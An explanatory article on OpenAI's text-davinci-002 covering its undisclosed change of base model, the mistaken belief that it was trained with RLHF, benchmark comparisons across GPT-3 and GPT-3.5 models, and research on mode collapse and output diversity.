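OpenAI released text-davinci-002 on 15 March 2022, less than seven weeks after making the instruct models its default. OpenAI had built it on a different base model from text-davinci-001 but did not tell customers so until late that year. Customers could take it for a revision of text-davinci-001 because of its name.

### The edit and insert release

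The announcement was mainly about two new features. One, called insert, let customers supply the text before and after a gap for the model to fill. OpenAI illustrated this with an outline. Given only the first heading, the model wrote a passage irrelevant to the second, but given both, it could connect them. Programmers often add code to the middle of a file, and OpenAI had originally developed insert for Codex.

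The edit feature took a text and an instruction for changing it, such as turning a poem into a letter. One customer told it to replace miles with kilometers, and it kept the miles and added the kilometers in parentheses. Early reactions like this are not evidence about text-davinci-002, because OpenAI ran edit on two separate models, text-davinci-edit-001 and code-davinci-edit-001.

OpenAI gave few details about text-davinci-002. It called the model the latest version of GPT-3, called code-davinci-002 the latest version of Codex, and charged the same price as for earlier Davinci models. In the replies to OpenAI's forum post *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a customer who had noticed that the new model knew more than text-davinci-001 about events since the start of the pandemic asked whether it still had 175 billion parameters. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff confirmed that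 the company had used additional training data "as recent as June 2021", but declined to give the size of the dataset and did not mention parameters.

### The undisclosed change of base model

OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by applying FeedME to GPT-3, but made text-davinci-002 by applying it to code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on both text and code. OpenAI disclosed this in the late-2022 model index, where it also made the name GPT-3.5 public. Until then, customers and researchers had good reason to think text-davinci-002 was GPT-3 with better instruction training.

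Some clues suggested that text-davinci-002 was a new base model. Its knowledge of the pandemic pointed to more training on ordinary text, since fine-tuning on a small set of answers was unlikely to teach it about a year and a half of world events. A user in the *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* thread reported that its code was mostly indistinguishable from Codex's, and recommended using it as a loophole for people without an invitation to Codex's private beta. The same thread mentions a limit of 4,097 tokens for the new model, about twice GPT-3's context window of 2,048.

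The index does not show whether OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 from scratch or trained GPT-3 further. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"), thought it very likely that OpenAI had not started from the original GPT-3. They pointed out that code-davinci-002 could take in 8,192 tokens. GPT models learn a representation for each position in a text, and GPT-3 had learned only 2,048 of them. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because OpenAI could have continued training GPT-3 on longer texts. Fu and colleagues also speculated that the new model might be much larger than GPT-3.

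OpenAI later made the names even more confusing by releasing davinci-002, which it describes as a replacement for the GPT-3 base models davinci and curie, with knowledge up to September 2021. This model is neither text-davinci-002 nor the model OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on.

### Which comparisons isolate which change

If text-davinci-002 solves a problem that text-davinci-001 gets wrong, the reason could be better instruction training, or it could be the code or newer text that the base model learned from. OpenAI may also have used newer demonstrations and ratings. Comparing the two models can't separate these explanations, so a gain from 001 to 002 doesn't show that instruction training improved.

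Other pairs of models are more useful, although none is perfectly clean.

| Comparison | Main change | What else differs or may differ |
|---|---|---|
| davinci and text-davinci-001 | FeedME training on GPT-3 | Possibly the exact version of GPT-3 |
| code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 | FeedME training on the newer base model | The context window, about 8,000 tokens for the base model and 4,000 for the instruct model |
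| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | PPO with reward models instead of FeedME alone | Newer human feedback, and possibly the starting model or its earlier training data |
| davinci and code-davinci-002 | The base model, with no instruction training on either side | Code, newer text, context window and possibly size, all at once |

The second comparison is valid only if code-davinci-002 had no instruction training. OpenAI called it a base model. Fu and colleagues thought OpenAI had very likely tuned it on instructions, because it could both reason and handle ordinary text, while earlier models were good at only one. But training on a mixture of text and code could explain that just as well, so OpenAI's description is more reliable.

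Some of the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could come from the starting model, if PPO started from a model other than text-davinci-002. OpenAI described text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which could mean that PPO started from text-davinci-002 or just that the new model was better.

### Scores on language-understanding tests

In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested all five of these models and the later chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on 21 datasets covering nine tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or finding the names in a text. They gave the models zero, one or three worked examples and tried three prompts in each case, except with davinci, which apparently had only one prompt per dataset.

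Because of OpenAI's API rate limits, davinci and code-davinci-002 were tested on only 100 questions per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Small differences in score are unreliable with so few questions, because a model that would get 70% right over a whole dataset could easily score 65% or 75% on a sample of 100.

The next table has one dataset for each task. Each cell gives the score with no examples, then with three. For the three newer models, each score is an average over the prompts. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but those for SQuADv2, CoNLL 2003 and TACRED are F1 scores, which penalize both wrong and missing answers. "Failed" means too many of the model's outputs were unusable for it to be scored.

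| Task and dataset | davinci | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of one feature of a laptop (SemEval 2014) | 79 → 96 | 85 → 83 | 93 → 97 | 86 → 85 |
| Sentiment of a film review (IMDB) | 78 → 85 | 93 → 91 | 89 → 85 | 92 → 87 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 52 → 79 | 63 → 78 | 79 → 92 | 68 → 85 |
| Names in a text (CoNLL 2003) | 11 → 47 | 19 → 36 | 69 → 55 | 55 → 62 |
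| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 31 → 35 | 39 → 45 | 57 → 75 | 47 → 72 |
| Parts of speech in tweets (Daily547) | 0 → 49 | Failed | 47 → 84 | 53 → 76 |
| How two people or things are related (TACRED) | 2 → 8 | 10 → 10 | 14 → 21 | 12 → 17 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 32 → 68 | 22 → 54 | 70 → 84 | 73 → 73 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC273) | 50 → 50 | 52 → 51 | 51 → 57 | 61 → 62 |

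As with davinci-instruct-beta, instruction training helped most when the prompt had no examples. Text-davinci-002 beat its base model, code-davinci-002, on 12 of the 21 datasets with no examples, but on only five with three examples. For example, on a test of whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, text-davinci-002 scored 63% and code-davinci-002 38% with no examples, but with three examples they scored 80% and 79%.

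The older pair shows a similar pattern. With no examples, text-davinci-001 beat davinci on 14 datasets, but with three examples, davinci beat text-davinci-001 on 13. On a set of restaurant reviews, davinci's score rose from 10% to 99%, mainly because only 13% of its answers had been usable without examples. Customers willing to write few-shot prompts could therefore do better with the base model on many of these tasks, which may help explain why some kept using it.

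The pronoun test may be an exception. text-davinci-002 still outscored code-davinci-002 when given three examples, so instruction training may have done more on this test than teach it the format. But the remaining gap is only five points, and random guessing would score 50%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that text-davinci-002 was better than its base model at judging whether sentences match and at working out what pronouns refer to, but similar or worse elsewhere, especially when the prompt included examples. They call this loss an "alignment tax", as OpenAI had. They also suggest that a model may do well on a type of task because its fine-tuning data included such tasks. text-davinci-001 was poor at finding names and could not label parts of speech in tweets even with examples, but it was fairly good at answering questions about a passage. Their explanation is plausible, since customers asked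 for answers and summaries far more often than for grammatical labels. OpenAI has not said which tasks were in the data, so nobody outside the company can check.

Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Ye and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 one example from SQuAD 1.1, an easier version of the passage test, it averaged about 59, but individual prompts typically scored about 19 points above or below that, so a researcher who tried only one prompt could have reached a very different conclusion about the model.

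Models with higher scores were not much more robust. Ye and colleagues used a program to alter the test questions, for example by rewriting a laptop review to reverse its opinion of a feature. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 fell from 86% to 57% on these altered reviews, code-davinci-002 from 93% to 59%, and text-davinci-001 from 85% to 54%. The drops were similar even though the models differed in base model and training.

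### Tracing abilities to code, instructions and RLHF

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI published the index, Fu and colleagues tried to work out where the models' abilities came from. They date text-davinci-002 to May or June 2022, although OpenAI had announced it in March. They also rated their confidence in their main claims.

| Claim | Their rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn to handle new kinds of task by training on many different instructions | Conclusion | At least four papers on instruction training |
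| Instruction training, with or without RLHF, brings out existing abilities instead of adding new ones | Strong hypothesis | It uses far less data than a base model's original training |
| Complex reasoning comes from training on code | Hypothesis | Models trained on code tend to reason better |
| GPT-3.5 does not descend from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | Educated guess | The longer context window and newer data |

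The claim about code concerned chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 could do this well, but GPT-3 could not. Fu and colleagues first wrote that text-davinci-001 couldn't do it either, but after another researcher corrected them, they wrote that it could, though much less well. They argued that instruction training was probably not the source of the ability, since OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-001 on instructions.

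They also noted that PaLM, a Google model whose training data included some code, could reason this way. Their intuition was that a program carrying out one operation after another resembles a person solving a problem step by step.

Like any comparison between the two generations of models, these can't isolate the effect of training on code, because code-davinci-002 also had newer text and a longer context window, and it may have been larger. Better evidence comes from code-cushman-001, an early Codex model with about 12 billion parameters. It sometimes reasoned better than text-davinci-001, which had far more parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference. But this is still only a correlation, and Fu and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause.

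They proposed comparing code-cushman-001 with two Google models of about the same size, T5, which had neither code training nor instruction training, and FlanT5, which had only instruction training. This would have separated the effects of the two kinds of training better, although T5 also has a different architecture from GPT-3. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with code and one without.

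The claim that instruction training mostly brings out existing abilities rests on how small that training is compared with the original training, an argument OpenAI had also made. OpenAI used about 77,000 prompts in total for its paper, and Google used only 0.4% as much computing to instruction-train one version of PaLM as it had for the original training. The argument is weaker for narrow skills, such as following an unusual output format, which a model might well learn from a few hundred examples.

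Fu and colleagues attributed the longer answers of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT to RLHF, along with ChatGPT's balanced answers on political topics and its refusals of improper questions. They were most surprised that ChatGPT also declined questions about events after its training data ended. They relied more on impressions gathered from other researchers than on measurements, because text-davinci-003 was less than a month old and ChatGPT was not yet on the API.

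Fu and colleagues had the impression that text-davinci-002 had lost some of its base model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and that text-davinci-003 had recovered part of it. This holds up fairly well. In Ye and colleagues' later tests with three examples, text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-002 on 16 of the 21 datasets. Fu and colleagues suspected that the recovery came from mixing ordinary text into PPO training, as OpenAI had done for the InstructGPT paper, rather than from human feedback. OpenAI has not said whether it did this for text-davinci-003.

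### Whether 002 or 003 was the bigger step

After ChatGPT came out, people in an online discussion disagreed about how much RLHF had improved OpenAI's models. One person who had used the API most days for about a year thought the big improvement had come with the move from davinci to text-davinci-002, and found the gain from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 much less clear. Another user agreed, adding that davinci needed careful prompting and tended to repeat itself, whereas text-davinci-002 would usually at least try to follow instructions.

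Someone replied that davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003. The step from davinci to text-davinci-002 therefore included a new base model as well as instruction training, while 002 and 003 both belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. One participant accepted this but thought it missed the main question, which was how much better the RLHF models were than the models customers had been able to use since March. If they were not much better, ChatGPT's free and convenient interface better explained the sudden excitement.

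Both sides were partly right. The change of base model doesn't make the first step any smaller for users, but it means instruction training can't explain all of it. A small step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 also doesn't show that RLHF does little, because text-davinci-002 had already been trained on human demonstrations and ratings.

Ye and colleagues' results offer rough support for the users who thought the step from davinci to text-davinci-002 was bigger than the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. With no examples in the prompt, and counting failed tests as zero, the median gain across the 21 datasets was about 19 points for the first step and about 4 for the second. However, the median gain from davinci to code-davinci-002, before any instruction training, was already about 18 points, and the gain from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 was only about 2. On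 these tests, the new base model seems to account for most of the improvement from davinci to text-davinci-002.

The tests probably understate how much instruction training helped customers, because the prompts usually ended with a cue such as "Answer:", which indicates what a base model should write next. When Ye and colleagues removed that word from davinci's prompts, the share of usable answers fell from 100% to zero on MRPC and from 86% to zero on SNLI. They did not repeat this experiment with code-davinci-002, so it isn't clear how much the newer base model depended on the cue.

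## The mistaken belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF

For much of 2022, many researchers mistakenly believed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, a reasonable conclusion from what OpenAI had told them. The model had only received supervised fine-tuning, but the mistake led some researchers to blame reinforcement learning for its odd behavior.

### How one name covered three training methods

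In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI called RLHF its "core technique" for training InstructGPT models, described the steps from demonstrations to PPO, and told customers that these models were now the API's default. It disclosed only in a footnote that the deployed models used "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication. It did not mention that this method left out PPO, a difference many readers would not have considered slight. OpenAI published the footnote almost seven weeks before text-davinci-002, so readers could not have learned from it how that model was trained.

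The name InstructGPT made the mistake easy, because OpenAI used it for models trained in three different ways.

| Where OpenAI used the name | Models it meant | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| The InstructGPT paper | Research models | PPO with reward models |
| Another footnote to the announcement | The instruct models deployed in January 2021 | SFT on demonstrations |
| The main text of the announcement | The new API defaults, including text-davinci-001 | FeedME |
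| The API documentation | text-davinci-002 | FeedME |

Ouyang and colleagues wrote "We call the resulting models InstructGPT" about models trained with RLHF, and the API documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model. Together, these statements suggested that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Trade reporters had already made the same connection for the models that became the API defaults in January. In February 2022, InfoQ wrote that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 for its "new default tool".

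### The correction in November 2022

In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", a post based on work done at the AI safety company Conjecture. Most of the post was about text-davinci-002. Mode collapse, a term from research on generative adversarial networks, is a sharp narrowing of a model's outputs, so that it gives nearly the same answer each time someone samples from it.

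After publishing the post, janus heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, added a correction at the top, and left the rest unchanged, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever RLHF appeared as the model's training method.

janus could not remember how the assumption had turned into a certainty. For months, janus had told dozens of people about the model's strange behavior "due to RLHF", and none of them had objected. Some were people janus assumed would know, so their silence seemed like confirmation. janus apologized for helping to spread what the correction calls a "misinformation cascade".

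The model's behavior had also seemed to confirm the belief. A base model lowers its loss by being only as confident as the evidence warrants, whereas reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied. When text-davinci-002 turned out to be extremely confident about arbitrary details, RLHF looked like the obvious cause, and people then treated that confidence as evidence that the model had been trained with RLHF.

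A moderator of the forum that hosted the post had featured it partly because it seemed to show how RLHF changes language models. The moderator later added that they would probably not have featured it had they known that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF.

OpenAI settled the question within weeks, when its late-November model index listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME and text-davinci-003 under PPO with reward models. The index came ten months after the footnote and eight months after customers had started using text-davinci-002. Because text-davinci-003 was new, anyone who had studied text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 to learn about the effects of PPO had studied models trained without it.

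### Near-certain answers to open questions

The correction changed the explanation for janus's observations but not the observations themselves. Most of them came from prompting a model and looking at the token probabilities the API returned.

When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies to the effect that there was no one answer, even at temperature 1, where the API samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. It used almost the same template when asked whether AIs are real. The base model davinci gave much more varied replies. text-davinci-002 often gave the next token a probability above 99%. If every token in a 30-token reply has a probability of 99%, the chance of getting the same reply again is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 80% per token, it is about 0.1%.

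The model's answers about bugs were less consistently hedged than the post suggested. A commenter who entered only the question found a 38% chance that the reply would begin with "Yes", a 36% chance of "There", which usually led to a hedged answer, and a 12% chance of the first letter of "Bugs are real". At temperature 0, the model's reply was that bugs were real. Asking it to answer clearly and concisely raised the chance of a straightforward answer above 95%. Another reader who repeated the test had guessed from the post that about 90% of replies would hedge. The model's outputs were still narrow, since a few stock replies covered most of the probability.

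### Measuring variety with entropy

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model can give four answers to a question. The table shows the entropy for three invented sets of probabilities. The last column is 2ᴴ, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

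| Distribution | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Entropy | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |
| Uneven | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.36 bits | 2.6 |
| Collapsed | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 bits | 1.2 |

The collapsed model can still give all four answers, but ten samples will usually contain only one or two of them.

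Low entropy is good when a question has one right answer, so a model asked for the capital of France should have an entropy near zero. A request for random numbers is a better test of mode collapse because the user has asked for varied output.

### Random numbers and dice

janus asked several models for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. With other prompts, text-davinci-002 gave its top number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, and the number was usually 97, 33 or 42. A perfectly even choice among the 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.87 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven numbers.

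People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model could be imitating a person who says the first number that comes to mind. To rule this out, janus tried prompts in which someone only reports the result of rolling a fair die. text-davinci-002 favored the highest number, and a commenter who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave 6 a probability of more than 73%.

davinci was not text-davinci-002's base model, but janus also checked code-davinci-002, which was. Its predictions were typically very similar to davinci's and apparently unrelated to text-davinci-002's. The preference for 97 therefore probably came from the instruction training and not from the newer base model.

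The training had not removed the ability to produce an even spread of numbers. When the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002's numbers were spread more evenly than davinci's, though less evenly than code-davinci-002's. Putting the same code inside a chat brought much of the bias back.

### Replies that returned to the same ending

janus also tested what happened when a reply started to go somewhere else. At temperature 0, text-davinci-002 answered a version of the question about bugs by concluding that each individual must decide whether to believe in them. janus changed a word partway through and had the model continue from there. The new text fitted the change but reached almost the same conclusion. janus then inserted a claim that some people believe in bugs only because they mistake shadows for real things. The model worked this into its answer, and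 the final sentence was identical to the original one.

janus called such endings "attractors", by analogy with states that a physical system returns to after a disturbance. The pull had limits. After one of the changes, the model concluded that bugs were probably real, though it was still highly confident about each token. janus had not found similar attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

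A story in the style of the message board 4chan made janus doubt a simple explanation. Its narrator was a lawyer hired, through the engineer Blake Lemoine, to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. In text-davinci-002's completions, the lawyer kept leaving just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training data might well have contained cautious answers to controversial questions, but was unlikely to contain many stories like this. janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to prompts unlike those in the training data.

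### Why a higher temperature did not restore variety

Some people suggested that text-davinci-002 was behaving like a base model at a lower temperature. If so, raising the temperature should have made its outputs normal again. Raising it to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the replies soon turned into nonsense, but until then they stayed close to the usual template.

A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99% and one sensible alternative has 0.5%, with 10,000 nonsensical tokens sharing the last 0.5%. At a temperature of 1.9, the most likely token falls to 17% and the sensible alternative rises to only about 1%. The nonsensical tokens rise to a combined 82% because there are so many of them, though each one is still very unlikely.

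The random numbers are stronger evidence against the temperature explanation. Changing the temperature never changes which tokens are more likely than others. If instruction training had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the base model's most likely number, 42, would have stayed the most likely. It sometimes did in text-davinci-002, but with many prompts the most likely number was 97 or 33.

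Mode collapse also depended on the prompt. Questions and instructions, which resemble the training data, were very likely to cause it, and the model readily repeated phrases from the prompt. Worked examples could prevent mode collapse. For example, text-davinci-002 at first described different letters with the same few rectangles and lines, but its descriptions became fairly accurate after janus supplied examples that described each letter differently.

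The post did include two cases of mode collapse caused by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's summarization researchers had deliberately trained one model too hard against its reward model, and its summaries all followed one strange template with recurring typos. Paul Christiano told janus about the other model, which OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever story it started with, it ended up describing a wedding party. These cases show that PPO can cause mode collapse when pushed too far, but not how much it causes at the settings a company would use for a product.

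### Testing whether RLHF makes the difference

In early 2023, other researchers at Conjecture compared models with and without RLHF. By then they could use text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. They first used davinci as the base model but switched to code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out that it was the right one.

They reused janus's two requests for a random number, one written as a question and answer and the other as a chat with an AI assistant. They added prompts of their own, including a Python session and a terminal command. For each prompt, they calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities over the possible numbers. The API did not return every token's probability, so they also calculated an upper bound on the entropy by spreading the missing probability evenly.

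text-davinci-003 did not have text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97. On one prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, although this result is weak because text-davinci-002 mostly did not respond with a number from 0 to 100. Across the four prompts they compared, the researchers found no consistent pattern of the base model having the highest entropy. They concluded that RLHF did not seem to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning.

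They also gave davinci part of the story about LaMDA's lawyer. In six of ten completions, someone left within five lines, and three of the others got stuck in repetition. This weakens the story as evidence about instruction training, since davinci had none and produced much the same ending. However, they used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's outputs more alike.

The main objection was to measuring entropy one token at a time. A commenter pointed out that the model in Christiano's example might have had normal entropy, with many possible words at every step, even though every story ended at a wedding. The commenter had recently tried writing Japanese waka poems with both instruct models. text-davinci-002 varied its subjects and form easily, but text-davinci-003's poems were all unusable because they read like greeting cards. In the commenter's experience, davinci was the most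 varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 the least.

This is only one user's impression, but later research supports the point about measurement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in wording and in meaning for Olmo 3, a family of open models. In stories by a version trained to reason before answering, the score for variety in wording was 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base model, while the score for variety in meaning was 0.20, down from 0.54. A test based on the next token could easily miss this loss of variety in meaning.

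The Conjecture researchers accepted that the effect was hard to measure. They had tried comparing whole completions with OpenAI's embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, but gave up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart. They also said they were not denying janus's results. After OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, which showed that RLHF had made the model's probabilities less reliable, they added that some RLHF models clearly had lower entropy.

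A different reader tried the die prompt on text-davinci-003, but the model gave almost no probability to the numbers 1 to 6 and much more to outputs such as "X" or a blank line to fill in. Comparing the probabilities of the numbers would have meant comparing tokens the model almost never produced. The follow-up is good evidence that RLHF does not always cause the collapse janus saw, but it used too few prompts to show that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning narrow outputs equally.

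### Whether the penalty in PPO protects variety

The Conjecture researchers suggested that PPO might preserve variety because it penalizes drifting from the starting model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the starting model's outputs are varied, the penalty limits how much of that variety PPO can remove. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty.

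The argument depends on how strong the penalty is. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the distribution that best balances reward against the penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π_ref is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. If β is 0.1, the better answer ends up with 73% of the probability they share. If β is 0.02, it ends up with 99.3%. The penalty is present in both cases, but only the first leaves much variety.

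Later research fits this picture. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity if the base model was already capable, but lowered training accuracy somewhat. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximizing average reward. If one joke gets an average reward of 0.90 and another gets 0.89, a model maximizes its average by telling the first joke every time. A KL penalty counters this pressure but does not remove it. OpenAI has not published β for text-davinci-003, so this argument can't be used to predict how varied that model's outputs should have been.

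### The study of 4,374 stories

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) looked at whole stories instead of single tokens, using davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Each prompt asked for a story, folktale or political allegory by a particular kind of author, varying the intended audience and the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. Each model wrote one story at temperature 1 for each of the 1,458 combinations.

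Hamilton then used a program that groups texts with similar vocabulary into topics. It found no coherent topic in most of the two older models' stories, but it found many more topics in gpt-3.5-turbo's. In this test, more topics are a sign of repetition, because the program can only form a topic when several stories share distinctive words. One topic consisted of "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred no matter what kind of author the prompt described.

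The clear change in Hamilton's results is between text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, though Hamilton presents them as mode collapse increasing with each version of GPT-3. text-davinci-003 had PPO training and davinci-instruct-beta did not, yet neither showed gpt-3.5-turbo's repetition. This is consistent with the Conjecture researchers' view that RLHF alone does not determine how much a model repeats itself. The study did not include text-davinci-002 or a base model, so it cannot show whether the narrowing janus saw would have appeared in stories.

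### Three explanations for the narrowing

One explanation is that text-davinci-002 imitated a narrow set of answers. Karouzos and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence that supervised fine-tuning can cause this without reinforcement learning. They trained models in three ways. The Think models first learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then had DPO, which trains directly on preferences between pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning.

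The table gives the average change in semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Further supervised fine-tuning, which produced the Instruct models, restored a median of 40% of that loss, probably because the Instruct examples came from more sources. The table therefore shows that imitating the wrong data can be enough to make a model much less varied. It does not show what PPO on human preferences would have done, because the reinforcement learning here rewarded answers that a program could check.

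Skobelev and colleagues make a similar point about fine-tuning in general. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt matched, and compared this with the rate for people. Before fine-tuning on survey responses, three of their four models were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as repetitive as the survey respondents. After fine-tuning on enough responses, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level. By this account, a fine-tuned model with little variety was trained either on uniform answers or on too few varied ones.

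FeedME could easily have produced uniform answers, since OpenAI kept only samples that met a single standard. But this explains cautious replies better than it explains the number 97, because labelers would have had no reason to prefer 97 and the data may have contained few requests for random numbers.

A second explanation is that text-davinci-002 got its narrowness from earlier PPO models, which may have generated some of its training samples. A commenter argued that RLHF would then have caused the narrowness, and fine-tuning would only have copied it. The Conjecture researchers objected that RLHF samples were probably not the source, because text-davinci-003 did not favor the number 97. This objection is weak, because text-davinci-003 came out eight months later and cannot have generated text-davinci-002's training data. The PPO models OpenAI had before March 2022 might have behaved differently.

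Some of text-davinci-002's answers about bugs resemble the inappropriate hedging that Scale reported in InstructGPT. This resemblance doesn't necessarily support this explanation, because labelers could have directly taught text-davinci-002 to hedge, by giving cautious answers a 7.

Labelers' tastes could also have narrowed the data in other ways. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically favor familiar text when they compare answers. They found this "typicality bias" in preference datasets and think it plays a central role in mode collapse. A reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would also learn this bias. Their study is about preference data, but a labeler who likes familiar answers would presumably also give more of them a 7.

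Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. *Verbalized Sampling* and janus's Python prompt share the idea that a model may still be capable of variety but not show it when asked in the usual way. The particular wording may matter less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Zhang and colleagues' method did about as well as simply asking for many answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers requested, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the simple request and 87.2% with Zhang and colleagues' method. A smaller Llama model's coverage was 92.4% with the simple request and 93.8% with their method.

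The third explanation is that some of the narrowing was intended. A commenter on janus's post gave the example of a model that assigns a claim an 80% probability. A base model might say "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the rest. OpenAI wanted an instruct model to say "Probably" every time. The commenter thought that fine-tuning mostly taught a model to give its single best answer wherever it could, and that this behavior carried over to unfamiliar prompts.

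Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that some variety is lost because answers improve, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers. When they repeated their comparison using only correct outputs, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss came from a narrower range of correct answers.

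Giving the best answer every time makes no sense for random numbers, because no single number is best. Labelers who saw one answer at a time could not have corrected this, because "97" is a good reply to any one request and the problem only appears when the model gives the same reply to hundreds of people. The commenter made this point about reward models, which score each output on its own, but it applies equally to FeedME's ratings.

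The problem has lasted well beyond text-davinci-002. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that newer models trained to follow instructions tended to choose 7 when they should have picked numbers evenly. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, they also became almost fully predictable in some situations. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

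Text-davinci-002 most likely learned from a limited range of approved answers and generalized too broadly from them, favoring one good answer even where its answers should have varied. This would explain both its stock replies and its biased random numbers without reinforcement learning. Samples from PPO models may have narrowed its outputs further, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing more about the data. None of the three explanations explains why the model favored 97 in particular.

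### What OpenAI never disclosed

OpenAI could have answered several of these questions, but its public account of FeedME has some large gaps:

- **The size of the datasets.** OpenAI never published how many demonstrations and top-rated samples it used for text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002, or how much the two training sets had in common.
- **The models that wrote the samples.** OpenAI never named them or confirmed whether any had been through PPO.
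- **The training settings.** OpenAI did not publish the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, or the relative weight of human and model-written answers.
- **The promised publication.** In 2026, the footnote to the January 2022 announcement still described it as forthcoming. OpenAI does not appear to have published a paper on the method.
- **A permanent public record.** OpenAI has removed the model index from its website. The page survives in a web archive and in other people's quotations from it.

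## Use as research baselines, and retirement in January 2024

Researchers ran many experiments on text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 while knowing little about how OpenAI had trained them. This was not a problem when they compared two prompts on the same model, but it made differences in performance between models hard to explain.

### Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompts originally contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could often replace the examples. They queried the model twice for each question. The first prompt ended with that sentence, and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt contained the question, the reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model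 filled in the answer.

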